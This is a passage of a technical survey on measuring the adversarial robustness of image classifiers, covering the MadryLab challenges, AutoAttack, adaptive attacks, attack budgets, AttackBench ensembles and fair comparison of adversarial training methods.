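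In MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017), the organisers at first kept the network weights secret, so entrants had to make their adversarial examples on other networks. The best of these transfer attacks reduced accuracy to 92.76% on MNIST and 63.39% on CIFAR-10. The organisers then released the weights and opened leaderboards for white-box attacks. The table gives results for the same two networks from those leaderboards and later studies.

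| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start (2017) | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD, 50 starts on MNIST (2017) and 10 on CIFAR-10 (2018) | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack (2018) | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| AutoAttack (2020) | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Guided Local Attack (2021) | 88.00% | |
| Consensus-based attack without gradients (2026) | 88.53% | |

Each PGD run used 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. When MadryLab stopped accepting MNIST entries in May 2022, the lowest accuracy was 88.00%.

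Stronger attacks have lowered accuracy under attack on MNIST by 1.62 points, or 162 of the 10,000 test images, from the 50-start PGD result of 2017. On CIFAR-10, accuracy has fallen 3.00 points from the result of a single PGD-20 run. Repeating that attack with ten starts accounts for 1.83 of those points, and all the new methods up to and including AutoAttack account for the other 1.17. Restarts had a much larger effect here than Doldo and colleagues found on the network of Carmon and colleagues, probably because 20-step runs miss more adversarial examples that a second attempt could find than runs totalling 500 steps do.

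These changes are small given that people spent years competing for the top of a leaderboard. The 2017 figures were too high, as upper bounds usually are, but close enough to support the claim that the networks were robust at these budgets. Over the same period, other defences lost 30 or 40 points in a single retest.

Attacks that don't use gradients give similar results. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports that SignHunter, which uses only the network's outputs, reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 queries per image. The CIFAR-10 figure is almost the same as for one run of PGD-20, which has full access to the network.

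The most recent figure in the table comes from Roith and colleagues. Their attack keeps a population of altered pictures. At each step it averages them, giving far more weight to those closest to causing an error, then moves the pictures towards that average and adds random noise. Pictures far from the average receive more noise, so the search narrows as they come together.

Roith and colleagues point out that this attack lowers accuracy below PGD's 89.62%, but it uses up to a million queries per image, while 50 runs of 100-step PGD use 5,000 gradients. Square Attack had already reached 88.25% with the same million queries. The result is better evidence about the network than about the new attack, because a different kind of search with a very large budget found no lower accuracy than the attacks of 2019 to 2021.

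On the MNIST network, an attack without gradients found more errors than gradient-based ones, a mild form of a warning sign from the previous section. Within AutoAttack, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD left it at 90.57%. Square Attack was also the strongest attack in AutoAttack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. The threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their network could explain this, since they flatten the gradient for small changes to a black pixel. The gradients are still useful, though, since PGD from more varied starting points reduced accuracy to 88.13%.

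### When a test needs an adaptive attack

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, which makes its results comparable but prevents it from adapting to an unusual design. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined this problem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by attacking thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the published claims. Most of the defences gave no benefit over a baseline network.

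The designers of these defences had considered adaptive attacks. The share of defence papers that included one had risen from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking whether it suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known techniques. The original evaluations had lacked a diagnosis of how each defence worked.

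One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all by Xiao and colleagues, shows what such a diagnosis involves. In an ordinary network, each layer sets negative outputs to zero and passes on the rest. In this defence, a layer passes on only its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. Xiao and colleagues chose this rule to deprive attackers of useful gradients.

When k is 1, a layer with outputs of 5.0, 4.9, 2.0 and 1.0 passes on 5.0, 0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture moves the first two outputs to 4.9 and 5.0, the layer passes on 0, 5.0, 0 and 0. Two of the values it passes on have changed by 5.0, where an ordinary layer's would have changed by 0.1. Real layers have thousands of outputs, so such swaps happen all the time as the picture changes. The gradient at any point is correct for the current winners, but an attacker can't use it to predict what happens after the next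 swap.

AutoAttack's results on this network, at ε = 0.031, fit that description closely:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.28% |
| Figure in the original paper | 52.4% |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (worst case) | 18.50% |

FAB finds no errors, presumably because it relies on the decision boundary being nearly flat close to the image. Square Attack does best because it only compares outputs before and after a fairly large change to the image, so the swaps in between don't affect it.

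AutoAttack was enough to refute the published 52.4%, and it showed that the network was far less robust than one trained with plain adversarial training. But 18.50% is a poor estimate of the true adversarial accuracy. Square Attack beat the best gradient attack by nearly 12 points, even though it has a limited number of queries and chooses its changes at random. A search that followed gradients, as PGD does, but was unaffected by the swaps, as Square Attack is, should find more errors.

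An adaptive attack can do this by estimating the slope instead of computing it, as SPSA does. If the probes span many swaps, their average shows the overall trend of the loss, and PGD can follow it. Tramèr and colleagues list k-winners-take-all both among the defences that need a different way of optimising the loss and among those whose designers used too weak an attack for adversarial training.

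Other defences need different changes to the attack. If a defence rejects suspicious pictures, for instance, an attack that only aims to change the class may produce pictures that the detector catches. Testers can instead pick a genuine picture from another class and alter the original until its values in an inner layer closely match those of the genuine picture, so that the later layers receive nearly the same values for both. Some defences also lead testers to build a complicated loss. Tramèr and colleagues found several such losses for which a higher value did not mean a stronger attack, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed with them.

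A tester should plan an adaptive attack when the network makes random choices, contains a step without a useful derivative, rejects inputs or runs an optimisation before producing its output. An adaptive attack may also be needed if Square Attack clearly outperforms the gradient-based attacks in the ensemble, or if one attack finds almost no adversarial examples where another succeeds, because the ensemble has then probably not found the worst case.

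### Do plain adversarially trained networks need one?

A plain adversarially trained network has none of these complications. It is an ordinary differentiable network with unusual weights, so a standard attack already targets the whole defence. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack left accuracy between 44.28% and 44.75%, and the worst case was 44.04%. Attacks with such different objectives would be unlikely to agree this closely if the gradients were misleading. In the 2018 retests, attacks without gradients also added almost nothing.

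RobustBench's leaderboard provides more recent evidence by listing the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated beside the AutoAttack result. The adversarially trained network from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* has 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% after an additional multi-targeted attack, a difference of two images in 10,000. A 2024 network with the MeanSparse operator fell from 72.08% to 68.94% when the attackers replaced the operator's gradient with an approximation, an even larger drop than that of the MeanSparse network in the first section. Both MeanSparse networks needed an adaptive attack because of the added operator, not because of the adversarial training.

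The leaderboard's test procedure somewhat weakens this evidence. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, but it generally excludes networks that have zero gradients, vary their outputs at random or run an optimisation loop at test time. AutoAttack is most likely to fail on these networks, so its good record on the leaderboard partly reflects the entry rules. For many entries, the lowest known accuracy is the AutoAttack result, perhaps only because nobody has tried a stronger attack.

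Defences can become tuned to any fixed test, including AutoAttack. If researchers repeatedly check a defence against AutoAttack and keep the versions that score well, they may select networks on which this ensemble happens to fail. The project's own description, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, mentions this possibility. It describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invites outside evaluations, especially where AutoAttack's software flags that the result may be too high.

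Networks trained with single-step attacks need more careful testing. The random-start FGSM network of Zhao and colleagues had no added components, yet even its best checkpoint was less than half as accurate under AutoAttack as under PGD-10. This is a reason to run the full AutoAttack ensemble on every adversarially trained network, but not yet to design a new attack for each one.

For a network trained with multi-step PGD and no added components, AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy is probably within about a point of what attacks using much more computation would find. On the MNIST challenge network, the best later attack lowered AutoAttack's estimate by 0.50 points. A difference that small rarely affects whether a network is judged robust, but it can reverse a close ranking.

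## Stating the attack budget

A report of adversarial accuracy has to state both the perturbation budget ε and the attack budget, which limits how much computation the attack may use on each picture. Raising either one usually lowers the measured accuracy, but for different reasons. A larger ε adds pictures to the ball the attack searches, so the network's true adversarial accuracy falls too. More computation doesn't change the true accuracy, but it brings the measured accuracy, which is an upper bound, closer to it. An accuracy of 50% at ε = 8/255 is therefore a different claim about a network from 50% at 4/255. If ε is fixed and only the number of steps changes, the claim stays the same, but 50% after 2,000 steps is stronger evidence for it than 50% after 20.

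### What "PGD-20" leaves out

Two attacks can both be called "PGD-20" and differ in strength, because the name gives only the method and the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255 and measured 45.8% accuracy on their main CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) attacked a network trained by the same method and with the same clean accuracy, 87.3%. They used 20 steps of 1.2/255, starting from the unaltered picture, and measured 48.3%. The two networks may differ slightly, so the attack may not explain the whole 2.5-point gap, but a reader who saw only "20 steps" would have no reason to suspect that the attacks differed.

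A complete description has eleven entries. Most of them have changed a published figure by more than the usual gap between two rival defences.

| What to state | What it has changed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.5 is a usual budget in ℓ2, but in ℓ∞ it can turn any picture grey | CIFAR-10 |
| ε and pixel scale | 8 on one scale is 8/255 on another | CIFAR-10 |
| Loss | 78.94% with cross-entropy, 40% to 43% with the CW loss | defence by Atzmon and colleagues |
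| Number of steps | 90.5% after 10, 0.5% after 100 | IG-Norm network, MNIST |
| Step size | 17.04% with ε/10, 4.39% with 2ε | defence by Mustafa and colleagues |
| Start | 56.1% from the original picture, 60.3% after a small random move | FGSM on the network of Mądry and colleagues |
| Restarts | 47.04% with one start, 45.21% with ten | CIFAR-10 challenge network |
| Target classes | 48.96% untargeted, 37.29% over nine targets | network of Zhang and Wang |
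| Images tested | one image is worth 0.5 points out of 200 and 0.01 out of 10,000 | any test set |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit rounding spoils the cross-entropy gradient once the true logit leads by about 17 | networks with large logits |
| Code version | optimality of 90.9% in one library and 26% in another | Auto-PGD, ℓ1 |

Even careful researchers can have trouble with the pixel scale. The 2019 text of Dong and colleagues' benchmark gives one network's training budget as 8/255, while the conference version, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, gives it as 0.031. On the 0-to-255 scale, 0.031 is 7.9, so an attack that rounds to whole numbers can change a pixel value by at most 7. Preprocessing can cause a much larger error. Suppose the code divides every pixel value by 0.25 before the image enters the network, and the attack applies ε = 8/255 after that division.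 The change in the original image is then at most 2/255, a quarter of the reported budget.

Testers should also report accuracy as well as an attack's success rate, because "success rate" has two definitions. Dong and colleagues divide the number of new errors by the number of images the network classified correctly before the attack. Cinà and colleagues, in *AttackBench*, divide by all the images and count an image the network already misclassifies as a success at distance 0. If a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and the attack fools it on 40 of those, the success rate is 50% by the first definition and 60% by the second, but adversarial accuracy is 40% in both cases.

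### Counting the computation

Each gradient step needs a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes its gradient. A PGD attack that runs k steps from each of r starts therefore takes k × r gradient steps, or twice that many passes.

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Passes per image | Passes for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, one start | 20 | 40 | 400,000 |
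| PGD-100, 20 starts | 2,000 | 4,000 | 40 million |
| C&W comparison of 2016, one target class | 200,000 | 400,000 | 4 billion |

For C&W, nine target classes would bring the total to 3.6 million passes per image. All three rows omit the single forward pass that checks each run's final image. The counts are otherwise maximums, because an attack that stops at the first error uses fewer passes on easy images.

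A count of steps alone can mislead because some steps take more forward and backward passes than others. Cinà and colleagues found that some code for C&W and for FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, computes the gradients of two logits separately, so each step takes two backward passes where one would do. One library's version of EAD, an ℓ1 relative of C&W, used 334 forward and 1,665 backward passes per image, or about five backward passes for every forward one. A budget of 2,000 passes allows 1,000 steps of PGD but only about 330 steps of that version of EAD. Square Attack uses no gradients, so each query takes one forward pass, and its 5,000 queries take as many passes as 2,500 steps of PGD.

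Attacks with the same pass count can also take different amounts of time. On CIFAR-10, two libraries' versions of nearly the same ℓ∞ attack each used about 1,990 passes per image, but one took 692 seconds and the other 282. A pass through a large network also requires more computation than a pass through a small one. Pass counts are still the best common unit for attacks on one network, provided the report lists forward and backward passes separately and gives the mean as well as the maximum.

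### When the order of defences changes

Dong and colleagues built their benchmark to give a comprehensive evaluation of existing attacks and defences, and one of their main findings is that the order of the defences depends on the settings. They ran 15 attacks on 16 networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, and kept each attack's settings the same for every network. Their main iterative attack was the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. These are five of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

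| Defence | FGSM, 1 step | Iterative attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| Ensemble of three networks trained to differ | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| Training for a certified bound | 36.6% | 34.3% |
| JPEG compression | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Random noise, averaged over several predictions | 29.0% | 23.5% |

When the attack increases from one step to 20, the ensemble goes from a tie with adversarial training to 36 points behind it, and JPEG compression goes from 2 points ahead of the noise defence to 20 points behind it.

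The ranking of the defences also changed with ε. TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss balances clean accuracy against robustness, was more accurate than PGD adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. Dong and colleagues conclude that results from a single configuration can't establish that one defence is more robust than another.

When the order of two networks changes with the number of attack steps, the shorter attack was too weak, and the longer attack's result replaces it. When the order changes with ε, both results may be correct. In the TRADES comparison, both networks had trained at about 8/255, where TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3%, and the order reverses somewhere between 13/255 and 38/255. This reversal doesn't affect the usual comparison, but it would matter to someone who expects larger perturbations.

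Dong and colleagues, like Carlini and colleagues before them, recommend reporting a robustness curve. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve from one set of distances, but a fixed-ε attack needs a search for each image. To find the smallest successful ε among the 64 whole values from 1/255 to 64/255, a tester can try 32/255, then 16/255 or 48/255 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. With PGD-20, this takes about six runs per image, or 120 gradient steps, compared with 1,280 steps to try every value.

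The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one ε will succeed at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack but not always of a real one. If a 20-step attack fails at 32/255 but would have succeeded at 10/255, the search never tries a smaller ε and records a distance that is far too large. This makes the curve, which is only an upper bound, too high. A few restarts at each ε reduce the risk.

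Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of iterations. They would consider a defence more resistant if it reached zero accuracy after 100 iterations rather than 10, although worst-case accuracy is zero in both cases. That difference would matter to an attacker who pays for every query, but in a white-box test the curve is more useful as the convergence check described earlier. Their C&W runs, for example, used 100 iterations for each value of c, against 10,000 in the 2016 comparison, so the accuracy in their C&W curves may well be too high.

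*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) builds on this benchmark, keeping the curves against ε and adding AutoAttack.

### Unequal budgets and faulty code

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but the older attacks have often been given less computation or worse code. AttackBench tries to remove both advantages. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Without changing the attack's code, it wraps the network in a counter that records every forward and backward pass, stops the attack at 2,000 passes and keeps the best adversarial example found by then.

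The AttackBench score compares an attack's robustness curve with one built from the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Scionis and colleagues, who build on this work in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call this second curve the attack frontier and the score the attack optimality index:

index = (A₀ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

A₀ is clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas are measured over budgets from 0 to ε₀. The product A₀ · ε₀ is the area left by an attack that finds no adversarial examples below ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1.

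Take the five images from the earlier C&W example, with invented distances for the best of the pool:

| Image | This attack | Best of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 1.00 | 0.506 | 0.468 |

An image counts as correct until ε reaches its distance, so the area is the average distance, with distances above 1.00 counted as 1.00. Clean accuracy is 0.8, and the index is (0.8 − 0.506)/(0.8 − 0.468), or 89%.

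The same attack can score very differently on this measure depending on the implementation. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scores 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scores about 26%. ART uses five random starts by default and the original uses one. More starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the limit of 2,000 passes at large values of ε before the search could reach small ones.

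On ImageNet, the original code does much worse in ℓ∞ than the version in another library, AdvLib, scoring 39.1% against 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib uses the DLR loss. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Croce and Hein found an average difference of 5.5 points between these losses over 43 networks, though they measured accuracy at one ε and not this index.

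Cinà and colleagues found implementations that crash when an index goes out of range or when a starting picture fails to fool the network, but these faults are harmless because they are obvious. A changed default raises the measured accuracy without producing an error message. A tester can guard against this by first running the installed code on a public network with well-known results. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, PGD-20 should leave about 47% accuracy and AutoAttack about 44%.

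*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses these results to criticize robustness testing more broadly. It says that researchers test attacks on different networks with different measures, that library developers rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and that some attacks get extra computation through restarts or internal searches. The paper is a short summary of AttackBench, so it adds no independent evidence, but its advice to audit an implementation before trusting it follows directly from the Auto-PGD results.

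### Ensembles with a chosen budget

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used AttackBench's index to build ensembles of attacks. They objected that AutoAttack tests one ε at a time, doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case, and doesn't let the user trade the accuracy of the estimate against computation.

The pool consists of seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which work in every norm. One is a new version of Auto-PGD that reduces ε after a success and increases it after a failure as it runs. Most of the attacks can run from five random starts, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, or 1,000 passes.

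A greedy procedure then divides the computation. It begins with nothing, considers giving each attack more passes in units of 100, and picks the increase that raises the average index most per added pass. It repeats this until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. This is the result for ℓ∞:

| Attack | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
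| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| Fast minimum-norm attack | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Primal-dual proximal attack | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |

Restarts take up 8,700 of the 12,000 passes. Each smaller ensemble is part of the larger ones, so a tester can stop at 4,000 passes and resume without losing work.

Scionis and colleagues chose the allocation on 17 networks and tested it on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each. They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack both over the whole curve and at the usual ε for each norm:

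| Result on the 13 held-out networks | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average index, 4,000 passes | 97.83% | 98.83% | 99.29% |
| Average index, 12,000 passes | 98.94% | 99.56% | 99.57% |
| Networks where the 12,000-pass index equals or beats AutoAttack's | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Networks where accuracy at the usual ε is no higher than AutoAttack's | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average difference in that accuracy, in points | −0.6 | −1.5 | +0.2 |

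A negative difference means the ensemble found more errors. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack found slightly more. The average gap is 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000, and the largest is 0.9 points. The gaps in the index are also mostly a few tenths of a point. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten values of ε and interpolate linearly between the results. Because the gaps are so small, the interpolation could determine the outcome of some comparisons.

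The ℓ2 improvement comes from 13 networks, none of which had trained on ℓ2 perturbations. Twelve had trained in ℓ∞ and one in ℓ0. The largest improvement, from 20.3% to 15.5%, is on an ImageNet network trained in ℓ∞. The other 17 networks include four CIFAR-10 networks trained in ℓ2 alone, and on those the 12,000-pass ensemble and AutoAttack agree to within 0.1 points. So AutoAttack's figure holds up well when the test norm matches the training norm, and the new ensembles help most when the norms differ.

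The number of passes AutoAttack needs depends heavily on the network. In ℓ∞ it averaged 192 passes per image on a network it broke completely and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy. The 12,000-pass ensemble uses more than either, but it returns the whole curve.

### Rankings along the curve

Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten values of ε. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and in ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some of this movement is expected, because results at the smallest budgets mostly reflect clean accuracy. In ℓ∞, they found only one pair of networks whose order reversed at values of ε above the usual one.

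One way to rank networks without choosing an ε is to compare each with the defence frontier, the curve given by the largest distance that any network in the set achieves on each image. A network's defence optimality index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, a network by Gowal and colleagues has the highest index, 87.7%, and the next two have 83.8% and 83.7%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, those two rank ahead of it, with 67.8% each against 66.5%.

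Neither ranking is wrong. The index avoids choosing a single ε, but giving equal weight to every budget up to the point where the frontier reaches zero is also a choice. That range may include perturbations large enough to change the correct answer, so accuracy at the training ε remains the better headline figure.

The curves can also save computation. If a new network's curve after 4,000 passes lies entirely below an older network's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new network without running more passes, which could only lower its curve further. This result holds for these ensembles, though a different attack might still lower the older network's curve.

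Both indices depend on the pool of attacks. If someone added an attack that found a distance of 0.40 for image 4 in the example above, the frontier's area would fall to 0.428 and the old attack's index would fall from 89% to 79%, even though its own distances had not changed. An attack with an index of 99% is therefore close to the best in the pool, but may still be far from the true minimum. The pool also contains only white-box attacks that use gradients, so they may all fail on a network that masks its gradients, and the index will still be high. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limit. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, and a tester who uses the new ensembles should add a gradient-free attack too.

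### Language models

Language models have no natural ε. The input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a realistic attacker can rewrite nearly all of it, so limiting the size of the change makes little sense and only the attack budget remains to be stated. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing whether prompts can make a model produce harmful output, records the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). It counts the search for a prompt separately from the sampling of outputs, because one attack may try a simple prompt thousands of times while another uses nearly all its budget to refine a single prompt. An attack's code also affects its measured strength. Correcting how tokens were handled raised one attack's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights and data.

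### A model report

This is what a full statement could look like for an invented CIFAR-10 network. All its results are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network and training | 18 layers; PGD-10 adversarial training, ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| Attacker | white-box; any wrong class counts |
| Norm, ε and pixel scale | ℓ∞, 8/255, values from 0 to 1 before any preprocessing |
| Images tested | all 10,000 test images; those already misclassified count as errors |
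| PGD: loss | cross-entropy and CW, in separate runs |
| PGD: steps and step size | 100 steps of 2/255; error at any step counts |
| PGD: start and restarts | uniform random start; 10 starts for each loss |
| PGD: target classes | none |
| Second attack | AutoAttack, standard version, which includes nine target classes |
| Maximum cost of PGD per image | 2,000 gradient steps: 2,020 forward and 2,000 backward passes |
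| Average cost of AutoAttack per image | 4,990 passes |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit; a 64-bit repeat on 500 surviving images found no new errors |
| Code | attack library 2.3.1, AutoAttack commit 4f1c9a2, seed 0; weights public |
| Check on the code | PGD-20 leaves 47.0% on the CIFAR-10 challenge network |
| Clean accuracy | 85.2% |
| Adversarial accuracy, PGD | 53.8% cross-entropy, 52.9% CW, 52.1% combined |
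| Adversarial accuracy, AutoAttack | 50.1% |
| Adversarial accuracy, worst case over all attacks | 50.0% |
| Robustness curve, combined PGD with steps of ε/4 | 2/255: 78.3%; 4/255: 70.4%; 8/255: 52.1%; 16/255: 18.9%; 32/255: 1.3%; 128/255: 0.0% |

If a results table has no room for all this, the essentials can go in the caption: "CIFAR-10, 10,000 images, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255; worst case over AutoAttack and PGD-100 (steps of 2/255, 10 random starts, cross-entropy and CW losses)." The rest can go in an appendix.

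## Comparing training methods fairly

A sound attack measures the robustness of one network. A training method can produce many different networks, depending on the architecture, the data, the length of training and other, smaller settings. A difference in any of these factors can make one method's network more robust than another's.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, looked up the training settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, and the batch size from 32 to 256 images. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

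Pang and colleagues then trained their own networks at ε = 8/255, changing one setting at a time. They mainly used WRN-34-10, a residual network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. Their baseline, PGD-10 training with a weight decay of 0.0005, reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 46.43% | 52.19% | +5.76 |
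| Optimiser from Adam to gradient descent with momentum | 46.52% | 52.19% | +5.67 |
| Architecture from 18 layers to WRN-34-10 | 48.51% | 52.19% | +3.68 |
| Twice the width (WRN-34-20) | 52.19% | 53.26% | +1.07 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 (slightly softened labels) | 52.19% | 53.00% | +0.81 |
| Standard PGD loss replaced by the TRADES loss | 52.19% | 53.83% | +1.64 |

Only the last row compares two training methods as papers usually present them, and the difference there is less than a third of the effect of weight decay. A new method could be several points worse than an old one at equal settings and still score higher if it used the better weight decay.

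This cannot be seen in clean accuracy, which was 85.87%, 86.14% and 86.07% for the three values of weight decay. Someone who tuned the network on unaltered images would have had little reason to prefer any one value.

### What "equal" should mean

All methods in a comparison should use the same architecture, training images and ε. Even the small difference between ε = 0.031 and 8/255 (about 0.0314) is visible in the measured accuracy. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES five times at each value, and its mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255.

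Keeping every other setting identical can be unfair, though, because methods may need different values. When Pang and colleagues changed the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, some functions did much worse with a weight decay of 0.0005 than with 0.00005. Batch size and learning rate also depend on each other. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%, but raising the learning rate by the same factor recovered most of the drop. It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning runs, choose its settings on validation images and publish those settings.

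The report should list the computation used to train each network as a separate entry. A training attack with k steps needs k + 1 gradients per image in each epoch, one for each step and one for the weight update. PGD-10 training for 110 epochs therefore takes 1,210 gradients per image, while single-step training for 30 epochs takes 60. A method that needs a twentieth of the computation may be worth using even if it is a few points less robust, but readers need both the computation and robustness figures to judge that.

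### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that test accuracy under attack can fall as adversarial training continues, whereas test accuracy in ordinary training usually keeps improving or levels off. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured test accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. It reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on the attacked training images kept rising.

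This is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual, and it affects networks trained with multi-step attacks too. Accuracy also fell on other datasets, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet at 4/255, though the ImageNet figure varied a lot over the last few epochs.

A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint, and early stopping means keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last. Rice and colleagues compared it with several standard remedies for overfitting on an 18-layer network:

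| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Weight decay (an ℓ2 penalty) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (hides a square of each picture) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of pictures and their labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by another network | 59.8% | 52.9% |

At the end of training, cutout is 6.4 points ahead of weight decay, but at the best checkpoints it is 0.3 points behind. Comparing final networks mostly measures how badly each one overfitted. The worst mistake is to compare one method's best checkpoint with another's last, since the weight-decay network's best checkpoint is 8.8 points better than its own last one. Apart from the extra images, none of the remedies improved much on early stopping alone, which reached 53.1%.

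The right time to stop training depends on the data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that without synthetic images, the best checkpoints in two runs of 400 epochs came at epochs 86 and 88. With 20 million synthetic images, the best checkpoint came at the end, and short runs left the network undertrained. A fixed schedule of 100 epochs would therefore suit training without synthetic images but handicap training with them.

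### Why selection needs its own images

Choosing the checkpoint on the test images makes the result look too good, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50% and independent sampling errors. On 1,000 test images, the best of them would score about 53% on average. Checkpoints from the same run tend to be right on the same images, so the real bias is smaller, but it grows as a researcher tries more settings.

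Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint, which scored 53.1% on the test set. The checkpoint with the best test score reached 53.3%. Choosing on held-out images therefore lowered the score by only 0.2 points, a small loss for a result that was not selected on the test set. However, several of their other results, including the 56.8%, come from checkpoints they chose using test images.

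The attack used for the selection also has to be strong enough. Selecting with FGSM after catastrophic overfitting would pick the collapsed network, because its accuracy under FGSM is so high. Pang and colleagues have a less obvious case. They tried a form of training that ends the attack on each image soon after it first succeeds, which makes the training examples milder:

| Training on WRN-34-10 | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
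|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Milder attack | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% |

Training with the milder attack lowers robust accuracy by 2.4 points under AutoAttack. The milder attack still looks better if a researcher measures only clean and PGD-10 accuracy, because clean accuracy rises by 2.7 points and PGD-10 accuracy barely changes. AutoAttack takes too much computation to run after every epoch, but a researcher can choose a few candidates using PGD on both cross-entropy and the CW loss, then run AutoAttack on those candidates with the validation images.

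### Standard PGD training and TRADES

TRADES is the best-known alternative to the standard loss. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) first split the errors under attack into two groups. Natural errors are images the network misclassifies even without an attack, and boundary errors are images it classifies correctly until an attack alters them. If a network misclassifies 14 of 100 clean images and an attack fools it on 32 more, there are 46 errors in total and adversarial accuracy is 54%.

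The TRADES loss has a term for each group:

L(x, y) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean picture x. The second term, weighted by the constant λ, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the network's probabilities move when the attack changes x to x′. This term doesn't use the label.

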